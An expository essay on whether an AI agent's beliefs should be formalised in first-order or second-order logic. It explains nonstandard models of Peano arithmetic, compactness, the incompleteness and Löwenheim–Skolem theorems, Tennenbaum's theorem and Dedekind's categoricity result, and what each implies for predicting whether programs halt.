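# Which logic should formalise an AI agent's beliefs and predictions, and how nonstandard models affect them

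## What it means to give an agent a logic

In AI research, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. One way to build an agent is to write its beliefs as sentences of a formal language and have it draw conclusions from them by fixed rules. The designer then has to choose a logic, and the two main candidates are first-order logic, whose sentences generalise over objects, and second-order logic, whose sentences also generalise over properties of objects. First-order logic has a proof procedure that derives everything that follows from the axioms, but no first-order axioms single out the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Second-order axioms can single them out, but no proof procedure derives all the consequences of those axioms. This matters because many things an agent may need to predict, such as whether a computer program will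 ever stop, can be expressed as statements about those numbers.

The idea of an agent that reasons in logic is nearly as old as AI itself. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker. It would hold a list of premises in a formal language, "most likely a part of the predicate calculus" (roughly, first-order logic), and deduce immediate conclusions from them. Some of these conclusions would be commands, which the program would carry out. McCarthy's main reason for the design was that people could improve the program's behaviour just by telling it things, with little knowledge of its inner workings. McCarthy (1988) still described logic as the most straightforward approach to AI, with facts about the world, especially the effects of actions, expressed as sentences of mathematical logic.

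### Sentences, proofs and models

A logic typically consists of a language together with a deductive system, a semantics, or both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000).

Suppose an agent has beliefs about time, and treats time as a series of moments with a first one. Its language needs a name for the first moment, 0, and a symbol S for "the moment after", so that S0 is the second moment and SS0 the third. It also needs variables x and y that stand for moments, the sign =, words such as "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). A grammar fixes which strings of these symbols count as sentences. The agent starts from two axioms, which it accepts without proof:

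1. ∀x ¬(Sx = 0). No moment comes before the first.
2. ∀x∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y). Two different moments never have the same next moment.

Axioms together with everything that follows from them make up a theory.

A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of the deductive system. The agent can prove from the two axioms that the second and third moments differ. If S0 = SS0, then axiom 2 gives 0 = S0, which axiom 1 rules out. A machine can check every step of a proof using only the shapes of the symbols, not their meanings.

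The semantics gives the symbols their meaning. An interpretation supplies a domain, which is any non-empty collection of objects, and assigns an object in it to the name 0 and an operation on it to the symbol S. A sentence that begins with ∀x is true in the interpretation if the rest of it holds whichever object in the domain x stands for. A model of a theory is an interpretation in which all the theory's sentences are true. The ordinary numbers, with S read as "add one", are a model of the two axioms. A clock with two positions that alternate for ever is not a model, because the first position comes after the second, which violates axiom 1.

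The axioms also have unintended models. One consists of the ordinary numbers plus three more objects A, B and C, with B next after A, C next after B, and A next after C. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used a similar structure in the 2012 dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*. Both axioms are true in this model, since nothing precedes 0 and no two objects share a next object. But A is three steps after itself, so the sentence ∀x ¬(x = SSSx), "no moment is three steps after itself", is false here, although it is true of the ordinary numbers.

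The rules of first-order logic are sound, meaning that whatever they derive from some axioms is true in every model of those axioms. Logicians show this by checking that no rule leads from truths to a falsehood. Since ∀x ¬(x = SSSx) is false in one model of the two axioms, the agent cannot prove it from them. Searching for a proof could not establish this, because there are infinitely many possible proofs to check.

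### Speaking of all moments and of all properties

The two axioms leave out the requirement that every moment can be reached from the first by going forward one step at a time. The natural way to add it is with the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and the property always passes from each moment to the next, then every moment has it.

In first-order logic the variables stand only for individual objects in the domain. Second-order logic adds a further kind of variable, X, for properties of objects and relations between them, together with quantifiers over these variables. Logicians usually treat a property as the set of objects that have it. With this addition induction becomes a single axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) gives in this form, except that it marks the successor with a plus sign:

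∀X ([X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(Sy))] → ∀y X(y)).

The axiom rules out the loop. Let X be the set of ordinary moments. X contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by the axiom it contains everything in the domain. A, B and C are not in X, so they cannot be in the domain.

A first-order language has no variable X, and the best it can do is a schema, a pattern that yields one axiom for each formula φ(x) of the language:

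[φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(Sx))] → ∀x φ(x).

This also rules out the loop, by a slightly longer argument given in Yudkowsky's dialogue. The formula ¬(x = SSSx) holds for 0, since 0 is not the successor of any moment. If the formula failed for Sx, so that Sx = SSSSx, then axiom 2 would give x = SSSx, and it would fail for x as well. So if it holds for x, it also holds for Sx, and by the schema it holds for every moment. The same argument works for loops of any length.

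The schema is still weaker than the single second-order axiom, because it covers only the sets that some formula defines. It therefore allows nonstandard models, which have extra moments after all the ordinary ones. The second-order axiom excludes these models only if "every X" ranges over every set of moments, which is one of the two ways logicians read that phrase.

### Arithmetic and programs that halt

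For most purposes an agent needs to add and multiply as well as count. The usual first-order theory for this is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has the two axioms above, now about numbers, four more that fix addition and multiplication step by step, and the induction schema for every formula of the enlarged language. The four are:

- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x

PA thus has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is "a routine mechanical task" (*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

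Arithmetic is useful to an agent mainly because sentences about numbers can describe computations. A single number can encode a finite list of numbers, so it can encode the complete record of a program's memory from its start up to some step. For any given program, there is therefore a formula H(t) of PA that means "the program has halted by step t", and for each particular t a computation can check whether H(t) holds. "This program halts" becomes ∃t H(t), which is a Σ1 sentence, meaning one in which some number passes a test that a computation can carry out. "This program never halts" becomes ∀t ¬H(t), which is a Π1 sentence, meaning one in which every number passes such a test.

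It is easier to prove a true claim that a program halts than a true claim that it never halts. If a program halts at step 97, the agent can work through the 97 steps inside PA, prove H(97), and conclude ∃t H(t). PA can prove every true Σ1 sentence in this way. If the program never halts, PA proves ¬H(0), ¬H(1), and so on for each number, but a single proof is finite and cannot contain all of these proofs, so the agent needs a general argument to prove ∀t ¬H(t).

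PA can often prove that a program never stops. For example, one program counts upwards and stops only if it finds a number equal to itself plus three. The induction on ¬(x = SSSx) shows that it never will, so an agent that reasons in PA can confidently expect it to keep running. Another program lists all the proofs in PA, one after another, and stops if it comes to a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent (if no contradiction follows from its axioms), this program never stops either, but PA cannot prove that it never stops.

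### Incompleteness, and two meanings of "complete"

That last fact is an instance of one of Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems. They concern formal systems, which are theories whose axioms and proofs a machine can recognise. The first, in a form that J. Barkley Rosser improved in 1936, is that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence of its language undecided, meaning that it proves neither the sentence nor its negation. The second is that no such system with a little more arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The sentence that expresses the consistency of PA is Π1, since it amounts to the claim that the search for a proof of 0 = 1 never halts.

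An undecided sentence can always be added as a new axiom, so the theorems do not show that any truth is unprovable in an absolute sense. Set theory, a much stronger first-order theory, proves that PA is consistent, and an agent that believed set theory would expect the search program to run for ever. But set theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent would have no proof that a search for contradictions in set theory runs for ever. However many axioms are added, some sentences remain undecided, as long as the theory is consistent and a machine can still recognise its axioms. The theorems do not apply to every mathematical theory, however. The theory of the natural numbers with addition alone settles every sentence in its language, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929, and so does the standard first-order theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. An agent with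 very limited interests could therefore avoid incompleteness, but an agent that reasons about programs in general could not.

Gödel also proved a completeness theorem in 1929, and *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021), an introduction for computer scientists, calls its relation to the incompleteness theorems "often confusing". Most of the confusion comes from two uses of the word "complete". A *logic* is complete if its proof procedure derives, from any axioms, every sentence that is true in all models of those axioms. A *theory* is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves the sentence or its negation. First-order logic is complete in the first sense, but PA, a theory in first-order logic, is incomplete in the second.

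PA does not prove its own consistency. If the consistency sentence were true in every model of PA, PA would prove it, because the logic is complete. So the sentence is false in some model of PA, and in that model the search program "halts" at a step that is none of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

PA has completions, which are consistent extensions that prove or refute every sentence in its language. Going through the sentences in order and adding each one that is consistent with PA and the sentences already added produces a completion. But no machine can carry out every one of these consistency tests, and by the first incompleteness theorem no machine can recognise the axioms of any completion. An agent therefore cannot compute a completion and reason from it, though it can have beliefs about completions, such as which one is correct.

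### Three things "the agent's logic" can mean

The question of which logic an agent should use can be about the language in which it writes its beliefs, the rules by which it infers, or the interpretation that gives its sentences their truth conditions. Textbooks present the three together, but in an agent, choosing one doesn't necessarily determine the others. Arguments about first-order and second-order logic tend to go wrong when people confuse them.

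The language determines which beliefs the agent can have. A first-order language with only 0 and S, like the one for moments above, has no general way to express that a program halts, whereas PA's language does.

The axioms and rules of inference determine which of these beliefs the agent reaches. Two agents may share PA's language while one starts from PA alone and the other also accepts that PA is consistent. The second then has a proof that the search program never halts and the first does not, so they may act differently. However, a program that supposedly implements a logical model can be incomplete or even unsound, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) points out.

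The interpretation determines what the agent's beliefs are about and whether they are true. Suppose two agents have the same axioms and rules, but "every number" ranges over the ordinary numbers for one agent and over a domain with additional numbers for the other. They write the same sentences in the same order, and nothing in their code shows the difference. This raises the question of what gives an agent one interpretation rather than the other.

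Giving an agent second-order logic, for example, could mean adding variables for properties to its language, adding rules for reasoning with those variables, or stipulating that the variables range over all properties. An engineer can do the first two by changing the agent's program. The third may not be a change to the program at all, but it is what gives second-order logic its power to single out the natural numbers.

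### How the question arose

McCarthy's programme struggled mainly with everyday problems, such as planning a trip to the airport, rather than with this difficulty. Those problems were hard because they involved so much common knowledge and because conclusions had to be withdrawn when new facts came in. The choice between first-order and second-order logic became a question about AI in a series of dialogues that Yudkowsky published on the forum LessWrong in 2012 and 2013. *Logical Pinpointing* treats axioms as a way to fix what the word "numbers" refers to, and argues that first-order axioms cannot do this. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* explains what this implies for halting programs. In *Second-Order Logic*, from 2013, a speaker asks whether an AI should think in first-order or second-order logic, and how the choice would affect what it does in the physical universe.

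That question divides into several. Why do first-order axioms always leave unintended models, and can an agent practically use a logic that excludes them? If an agent acts only on what it can derive, does the choice of logic ever change a prediction? Real agents are also uncertain. How much probability should they give to a program halting only after a nonstandard number of steps, can they learn to give it less, and what happens to their beliefs about their own beliefs? Does anything about an agent or its world determine which numbers it means? Today's most capable systems are trained neural networks in which nobody wrote down any axioms, and it is unclear whether they have a definite language, set of rules or interpretation.

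## Why first-order axioms always have unintended models

PA excludes the loop A, B, C from *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* because the formula x = SSSx is true of the three extra objects and false of every ordinary number. But an agent can't exclude every unintended model by adding first-order axioms that are true of the ordinary numbers, because in some models with extra numbers, every first-order sentence has the same truth value as it has for the ordinary numbers. The proof that such models exist depends mainly on the fact that proofs are finite.

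### Completeness and compactness

The completeness of first-order logic is equivalent to the claim that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model. To derive completeness from this claim, suppose a sentence θ is true in every model of some axioms but has no proof from them. Then the axioms together with ¬θ are consistent, since a proof of a contradiction from them could be turned into a proof of θ from the axioms alone. So they have a model in which the axioms are true and θ is false, contradicting the assumption that θ is true in every model of the axioms.

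The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a proof, due in part to Leon Henkin, that builds a model of any consistent set of sentences out of the language itself. The proof first adds infinitely many new names to the language. For each formula θ(x), it adds the sentence "if anything satisfies θ, then c does", where c is a new name that has not yet appeared. It then extends the result to a completion in the enlarged language. The domain of the model consists of the new names, except that two names count as one object if the completion contains the sentence equating them. A simple sentence is true in the model if the completion contains it, and one can then show that the same holds for longer sentences. The construction does not ensure that this model is the one the author of the axioms had in mind.

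A set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset of it has one. This is the compactness theorem, and it follows from the completeness theorem. Suppose the whole set has no model. Then, by the completeness theorem, there is a proof of a contradiction from it. The proof is finite, so it uses only a finite subset of the sentences. Since the rules of proof are sound, that subset has no model either. Second-order logic with its intended reading has no compactness theorem, which allows its axioms to single out the ordinary numbers.

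### A number larger than every ordinary number

Let x < y be short for ∃z (x + Sz = y), and y > x mean the same. Add to the language of PA a new name, c, and add infinitely many axioms about it:

c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, …

Here "3" stands for SSS0, and so on for the other numerals. Whichever ordinary number c names, at least one of these axioms is false, so the ordinary numbers are not a model of the enlarged theory.

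Any finite subset of the enlarged theory contains only finitely many of the new axioms, so one of them sets the largest lower bound on c, for instance c > 1000. The ordinary numbers, with c as a name for 1001, are a model of this subset, because PA's axioms, c > 1000 and all the smaller bounds are true there. The same works for every finite subset, so by compactness the whole enlarged theory has a model. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) gives the construction in this form.

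In that model, c names an object greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. If we drop the name c from the language, the object remains, so we have a model of PA that contains a nonstandard number. This model cannot be a copy of the standard model, because in a copy we can reach every object by counting up from 0.

The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to PA. The Open Logic Project's *Models of Arithmetic* applies it to true arithmetic, the set of all first-order sentences in the language of arithmetic that are true of the ordinary numbers. Finite subsets still have the ordinary numbers as a model, so true arithmetic has nonstandard models too. An agent that believed every arithmetical truth and no falsehood would still have beliefs that fit a domain with extra numbers. Embedding arithmetic in a richer subject doesn't help either. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models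 of True Arithmetic* points out that the compactness theorem also applies to a language that includes set theory and the real numbers, so the true sentences of that language also have models with nonstandard numbers.

Domains of a known finite size are an exception. An agent that took time to consist of exactly 256 moments could express that number in first-order logic and describe the moments' order completely. But it could not express that there are finitely many moments while leaving the number open. If a theory has finite models of every size, one can add the axioms "there are at least 2 objects", "there are at least 3 objects" and so on. Every finite subset of the resulting axioms has a model, so by compactness the theory has an infinite model.

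### The shape of a nonstandard model

PA's theorems are true in all its models, including the nonstandard ones, so we can use them to work out where the nonstandard numbers lie. PA proves that the only numbers below 4 are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it proves the corresponding statement for every other ordinary number, so no nonstandard number is smaller than an ordinary one. PA also proves that of any two different numbers one is smaller, so every nonstandard number is larger than all the ordinary ones.

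Take a nonstandard number c. It has a successor c + 1, then c + 2, and so on. PA also proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so there are c − 1, c − 2 and so on without end. None of these is ordinary, since counting up from an ordinary number for finitely many steps never leads to a nonstandard one. So c lies in a block that looks like the integers, with no first or last member:

… c − 2, c − 1, c, c + 1, c + 2, …

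A nonstandard model always has more than one block. The number c + c cannot lie in the same block as c, because then c + c would equal c + n for some ordinary n, and PA's cancellation law would give c = n. So c + c lies in a later block, and by the same argument there is another block after that. PA also proves that every number is even or odd, so some number d satisfies d + d = c or d + d + 1 = c. This d is nonstandard and lies in an earlier block than c. If x and y lie in different blocks, a number halfway between them (rounded down if necessary) lies in a third block between the two. The blocks are therefore densely ordered, with no first or last block.

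A domain is countable if some list (first, second, third and so on) contains all its members. Every countable dense order without endpoints has the same structure as the rational numbers. So every countable nonstandard model of PA has the same order, which consists of the ordinary numbers followed by one copy of the integers for each rational number, with the copies arranged in the order of the rationals.

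But these models can still differ in how their numbers add and multiply. *Tennenbaum's Theorem* (Smith, 2014) notes that PA has as many countable models, no two of them copies of each other, as there are real numbers. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (Hermes and Kirst, 2024) points out that PA proves the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + … + n exists for every n. A nonstandard model therefore contains this sum up to a nonstandard number c. Seen from outside, the sum adds all the ordinary numbers and infinitely many others, yet it has a single value. PA also proves the usual formula for such sums, so that value is c(c + 1)/2.

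### Why induction does not remove the extra numbers

PA's induction schema applies only to sets that a formula can define, so it would rule out the extra numbers if some formula φ(x) were true of exactly the ordinary numbers in the model.

Suppose some formula φ(x) were true of exactly the ordinary elements. Then φ(0) is true, because 0 is ordinary. If φ(x) is true, x is ordinary, so Sx is ordinary too and φ(Sx) is true. The induction axiom for φ is true in the model, so ∀x φ(x) is true there as well. But then φ is true of c, which is not ordinary, so no such formula exists.

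If a formula is true of every ordinary number in a nonstandard model of PA, it is therefore also true of some nonstandard number. Logicians call this overspill, and it holds even for formulas that refer to particular nonstandard numbers. So any condition that an agent reasoning in PA can write down to describe the ordinary numbers either leaves some of them out or, in a nonstandard model, also includes some nonstandard numbers.

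### Models of every infinite size

First-order axioms do not determine how many numbers there are. Georg Cantor showed that no list contains all the real numbers, so some infinite sets are larger than others, and the set of real numbers is called uncountable. By the upward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a first-order theory with an infinite model has models at least as large as any given infinite set. The proof is the compactness argument with more names. For example, we can add a new name for each real number and, for each pair of these names, an axiom that they name different objects. Any finite subset of the resulting axioms mentions only finitely many new names, and the original infinite model has enough objects for them. By compactness, all the axioms together have a model. The new names stand for different objects in that model, so its domain is at least as large as the set of real numbers.

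By the downward theorem, if a theory in a countable language has an infinite model, that model contains a countable one in which exactly the same sentences are true. To build it, we start with any countable collection of objects from the original model. Whenever a formula is true of some object in the original model, perhaps in relation to objects already collected, we add one such object. There are only countably many formulas, so the collection stays countable. The new objects may require further additions, so we repeat this step without end and take all the objects collected. Every existence claim that is true in the original model then has an example in the new one, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

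Leopold Löwenheim proved in 1915 that if a first-order sentence has a model, it has a countable model, and Thoralf Skolem extended this to countable sets of sentences in 1922. If such a set has an infinite model, the upward and downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorems together imply that it has a model of every infinite size. PA, and even true arithmetic, therefore has models with as many "numbers" as there are real numbers, and every first-order theory of the real numbers has a model with only countably many "real numbers".

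### Skolem's paradox

Skolem noticed that this looks like a contradiction for set theory. The usual axioms of set theory are first-order sentences, and they prove that some set is uncountable. If they have a model, they have a countable one. Some object m in this countable model satisfies the formula for "x is uncountable", but m can have only countably many members in the model because the whole model contains only countably many objects.

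Skolem resolved the apparent contradiction in the same 1922 paper by considering what "there is" ranges over. "m is uncountable" means that there is no one-to-one matching between the natural numbers and the members of m. In set theory a matching is itself a set, so in the countable model the sentence means only that no such matching belongs to the model's domain. A matching does exist outside that domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* explains that the contradiction seems to arise because we move between two readings of one formula, one with quantifiers over all sets and the other with quantifiers over the model's domain. The two readings can disagree even when the model interprets ∈ as real membership between sets.

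Missing sets also explain why an agent cannot single out the ordinary numbers by adopting set theory. Set theory can define the natural numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. That definition resembles second-order induction, and would succeed if the domain contained every set of numbers. But in a model whose "natural numbers" include nonstandard ones, the domain lacks the set of just the ordinary numbers, so the smallest set that fits the definition also contains nonstandard numbers.

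### Models that agree and models that disagree with the standard one

Nonstandard models differ greatly in how much trouble they could cause an agent. Some, such as the models of true arithmetic with the added number c, agree with the standard model on every first-order sentence of arithmetic. If a program never halts, true arithmetic contains the sentence that it never halts, so in these models it does not halt at a nonstandard step either. If an agent's sentences were about such a model instead of the ordinary numbers, the same beliefs would be true.

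Other nonstandard models satisfy some sentences that are false of the ordinary numbers. The usual example is a model M of PA in which PA's consistency sentence, Con(PA), is false. In M, some element p satisfies the formula for "x encodes a proof of 0 = 1".

This p cannot be an ordinary number, because PA proves that 0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, that 1 does not, and so on for every ordinary number. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves all of this too, but it also proves that some number does encode such a proof. Logicians call a theory like this ω-inconsistent. No contradiction follows from it, but it has only nonstandard models.

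In M, the program that searches for a contradiction in PA halts, but only at a nonstandard step. An attempt to prove by induction that the program runs forever therefore fails. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* explains that the agent would have to prove that if the program is running at step t, it is also running at step t + 1, and in M that is false just before the halting step. Because PA proves every true claim that a program halts, any program that really halts also halts in every nonstandard model of PA. The only possible error is that a program that really runs forever halts in the model.

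An agent can exclude M by adding Con(PA) to its axioms. But as long as a machine can recognise the axioms, they leave some sentence undecided. By the completeness theorem, that sentence is true in one model of the axioms and false in another, so at least one of these models disagrees with the standard model. True arithmetic excludes every model that disagrees with the standard one, but no machine can recognise its axioms.

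### What the "proof of a contradiction" is

Artemov calls p a "monster" proof and stresses that it corresponds to no actual derivation. Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, shows that some of p's starting points are not axioms of PA, so p is not, as one might naturally imagine, a derivation that starts from PA's real axioms and goes wrong somewhere very far along.

The argument depends on Andrzej Mostowski's 1952 theorem that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments, as stated in Artemov's *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025). PA has no formula that defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each fixed level of complexity it has a formula that defines truth for sentences up to that level. Any finite list of axioms has a highest level, so PA can rewrite proofs from the list to keep every line within a fixed level. It can then prove that the axioms are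 true and that the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, and conclude that the list does not lead to 0 = 1. More complex axioms require a different truth formula, so these separate proofs do not combine into a proof of Con(PA). As *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (2018) observes, Mostowski's theorem also implies that no finite list of PA's theorems can replace its infinitely many axioms, since PA would then prove its own consistency.

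Let a be the number that, in M, encodes the list of axioms used in the proof p. If a were ordinary, it would encode a real finite list of PA's axioms. PA would prove that list consistent, so the list would be consistent in M too. Therefore a is nonstandard. Pruss then shows that at least one entry on the list is also nonstandard. If the largest entry were ordinary, removing repetitions would leave a list of finitely many ordinary numbers, and its code would be ordinary.

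That entry satisfies the formula for "x encodes an axiom of PA", but it encodes no axiom. An ordinary number encodes a finite string of symbols. Decoding a nonstandard number the same way gives an infinitely long string, which is not a sentence. PA has only six axioms apart from induction, so the false entry must pass as an induction axiom for a "formula" of nonstandard length. PA is "inconsistent" in M because the formula that normally identifies PA's axioms is also true there of numbers that encode no axiom.

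If PA's axioms are listed in order, the claim that the first k of them are consistent is true in M for every ordinary k, by Mostowski's theorem. By overspill, it is also true for some nonstandard k, and it fails only for larger values. An agent that accepted ¬Con(PA) would therefore never find the contradiction it believed existed, however long it searched, and would never find a fault in any axiom it could write down.

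### Tennenbaum's theorem

The simplest nonstandard models of arithmetic are easy to describe, but they are not models of PA. The Open Logic Project gives one for a weak theory that has PA's six basic axioms but no induction. The model's domain is the ordinary numbers and one extra object a, which is its own successor. Any sum involving a is a, and so is any product, except that 0 × a and a × 0 are 0. Adding induction excludes this model, because PA can then prove that no number is its own successor.

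Stanley Tennenbaum showed in 1959 that there is no such easy example once all the induction axioms are included. The objects of any countable nonstandard model of PA can be labelled 0, 1, 2 and so on in some order, though the object labelled 5 may be a nonstandard number. Addition in the model then becomes a function that takes two labels and gives a third. Tennenbaum proved that no computer program computes this function, however the labels are chosen, and that the same is true of multiplication. The model's less-than relation can be computable, as Smith notes. Hermes and Kirst have checked several versions of the theorem with Coq, a program that verifies proofs step by step.

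A proof along the lines of Smith's goes as follows for addition.

1. Number all programs, and run each program k with k as its input. Let A be the set of programs that then output 0, and B the set of those that output 1. No program can sort all numbers into two groups with A in one and B in the other. Suppose program s outputs 1 for a group that contains all of A, and 0 for everything else, which includes all of B. If s outputs 1 on input s, it belongs to B, and so it should have output 0. If it outputs 0, it belongs to A and should have output 1.

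2. Choose a nonstandard number e in the model. Let C be the set of ordinary numbers k for which it is true in the model that program k outputs 0 within e steps. Every member of A is in C, since its run really ends after an ordinary number of steps, which is less than e. No member of B is in C, since PA proves that a program does not give two different outputs. So C separates A from B, and by step 1 no program can decide which numbers are in C.

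3. A single number can encode a finite set through its prime factors. With the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 numbered from 0, the set {0, 2, 3} becomes 2 × 5 × 7 = 70. PA proves that for every bound m, some number d is divisible by the kth prime exactly when program k outputs 0 within e steps, for all k below m. In the model this also holds when m is nonstandard, and then every ordinary k is below m. So one object d in the model encodes the whole infinite set C.

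4. Suppose a program could compute the model's addition. To find out whether 1 is in C, it would have to determine whether the prime 3 divides d. It could go through the objects q in the model until it found one for which q + q + q equals d, or equals d after adding 1 once or twice. PA proves that division with remainder always works, so the search ends. If there is no remainder, 1 is in C, and otherwise it is not. The same method works for every k, so the program could decide C, which contradicts step 2.

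Smith explains why the argument can't be shortened by using the fact that no program can decide which programs halt. A program that never really halts may halt in the model at a nonstandard step. So even if a program could compute everything in the model and list the programs that halt there, that list would not solve the halting problem. Using two sets that no program can separate avoids this difficulty, because any way of separating them will do, even one that is wrong about many programs in neither set.

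Richard Kaye's notes, *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, describe the result as a version of the Gödel–Rosser incompleteness theorem for models, and show that it holds for theories much weaker than PA. Nonstandard models that agree with the standard one on every sentence also have uncomputable addition, and no formula of arithmetic can define such a model.

An agent can still reason about nonstandard numbers. It can add the name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1 and so on, and prove that c + c is greater than c. But it cannot work out sums for all the objects in a particular nonstandard model, as it can for the ordinary numbers. Some philosophers have used this difference to argue that the ability to calculate helps to fix which numbers people mean.

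## What second-order logic pins down, and what it costs

PA's induction schema cannot rule out nonstandard numbers, because no formula is true of exactly the ordinary ones. Second-order logic replaces the schema with a single induction axiom that quantifies over sets. Under full semantics, where "every set" means every subset of the domain, this axiom and the two axioms about successor are categorical, meaning that all their models are copies of one another.

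### Dedekind's theorem

Richard Dedekind proved this in his 1888 book *Was sind und was sollen die Zahlen?* ("What are numbers and what should they be?"). In *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, Maddy and Väänänen (2022) trace his motive to the principle that science should accept nothing without proof if a proof is possible. They add that later authors had other purposes for such theorems, and that what works for one purpose may not work for another. That caution applies here because Dedekind's stated aim was not to explain how an agent's words get their meaning.

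The proof matches the objects in any model M with those in any other model N. Let 0 and S be zero and successor in M, and let 0′ and S′ be their counterparts in N.

1. Consider the relations that pair 0 with 0′ and that, whenever they pair x with y, also pair Sx with S′y. Let R be the smallest of these relations, which consists of the pairs they all share.

2. Let X be the set of objects in M that R pairs with exactly one object in N. X contains 0. If R paired 0 with anything besides 0′, we could delete the extra pair and still meet both conditions, since 0 is not a successor. Then R would not be the smallest such relation.

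3. If X contains x, it contains Sx. Suppose R pairs x only with y. Then it pairs Sx with S′y. If it also paired Sx with some other object, we could again delete the extra pair, because x is the only object whose successor is Sx, and R pairs x with nothing but y.

4. By induction, X contains everything in M.

5. The same argument with M and N exchanged shows that R pairs each object in N with exactly one object in M. So R is a one-to-one matching that respects zero and successor. It also respects addition and multiplication, because their axioms build up every sum and product one successor at a time.

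Step 4 works only if "every set" means every subset of M. X is defined using N and R, so the language of arithmetic may have no formula for it. Suppose N is the ordinary numbers and M is a nonstandard model of PA. R then pairs off the ordinary numbers in M but none of the nonstandard ones, so X is the set of ordinary numbers in M. No formula defines that set, so none of PA's induction axioms applies to it, but the second-order axiom does apply and is false in M.

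Since all full models of the second-order axioms are copies of one another, every sentence of arithmetic is true in all of them or false in all of them. So if a program never halts, "it never halts" is true in every full model, which is what it means to be a second-order consequence of the axioms. The same is true of Con(PA), provided that PA is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that second-order logic can pin down the real numbers in a similar way, with an axiom that every non-empty set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound.

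### No proof procedure derives all the consequences

To benefit from this, an agent would need a way to work out the consequences. Let A be the second-order axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, joined by "and" into one sentence. They can be joined because a single induction axiom replaces PA's infinite list. A sentence is valid if it is true in every full interpretation. For any sentence φ of arithmetic, A → φ is valid exactly when φ is true of the ordinary numbers. This is because A → φ is automatically true in any full interpretation where A is false, and any full interpretation where A is true is a copy of the ordinary numbers.

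Suppose some proof procedure derived exactly the valid second-order sentences. For each sentence φ of arithmetic, either A → φ or A → ¬φ is valid, so a machine could find out whether φ is true by going through the proofs until it reached one of the two. The sentences φ for which A → φ has a proof would form a consistent theory that includes PA and settles every sentence of arithmetic, and a machine could recognise its proofs. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a theory, so there is no such procedure.

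Richard Zach derives the result from Gödel's theorem in this way in *Incompleteness of Second-Order Logic*, and the logician Peter Smith suggests a shorter route in a comment there. The second-order axioms together with w ≠ 0, w ≠ 1, w ≠ 2 and so on have no full model, because induction leaves no object besides 0, 1, 2 and so on for w to name. But any finite number of these sentences have a model, so no sound system of finite proofs can derive a contradiction from the whole set. Zach replies that this shows only that no procedure captures what follows from infinitely many premises. A procedure for listing the valid single sentences might still exist, and ruling that out requires something like Gödel's theorem.

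Zach shows that even a machine that could look up whether any sentence of first-order arithmetic is true could not list the valid second-order sentences. If it could, second-order arithmetic could define its own truths, which a theorem of Alfred Tarski rules out.

Steven Landsburg, an economist who replied to Yudkowsky's *Logical Pinpointing*, concludes from the lack of a complete procedure that second-order logic "is not logic". Logic, Landsburg argues in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), is a mechanical system for drawing inferences from the form of sentences, and no computer can check a second-order proof. The last claim is too strong. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann set out a system of second-order rules in 1938, and a computer can check proofs in it as easily as first-order ones. The system extends the first-order rules to the new variables and adds the comprehension schema, which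 has an axiom for each formula φ(x):

∃X ∀x (φ(x) ↔ X(x)).

Under this axiom, some set contains exactly the objects that satisfy φ. There are similar axioms for relations, and axioms of choice, which allow infinitely many selections at once. No sound set of rules that a computer can check yields *every* second-order consequence. Rossberg (2004), in *First-order logic, second-order logic, and completeness*, accepts that there is no complete system but denies that this disqualifies second-order logic as logic. For an agent, whether it counts as logic matters less than what the available rules can derive.

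They can define truth for all first-order sentences of arithmetic at once, which PA cannot, so they prove Con(PA). But if the system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. In that case, a program that searches for a contradiction in the system will run forever. This follows from A under full semantics, but the agent cannot derive it.

### A question that full semantics settles without an answer

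Second-order logic can also express questions that set theory leaves open. One example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor refute it, assuming the axioms are consistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a second-order sentence that has a model if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true, and another that has a model if and only if it is false. The first sentence contains only variables and logical words. It is true when the domain consists of a copy of the natural numbers and one further object for each set of them, and every subset of the domain is either as large as the whole domain or no larger than the natural numbers. This last condition is the continuum hypothesis,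 because there are as many sets of natural numbers as there are real numbers.

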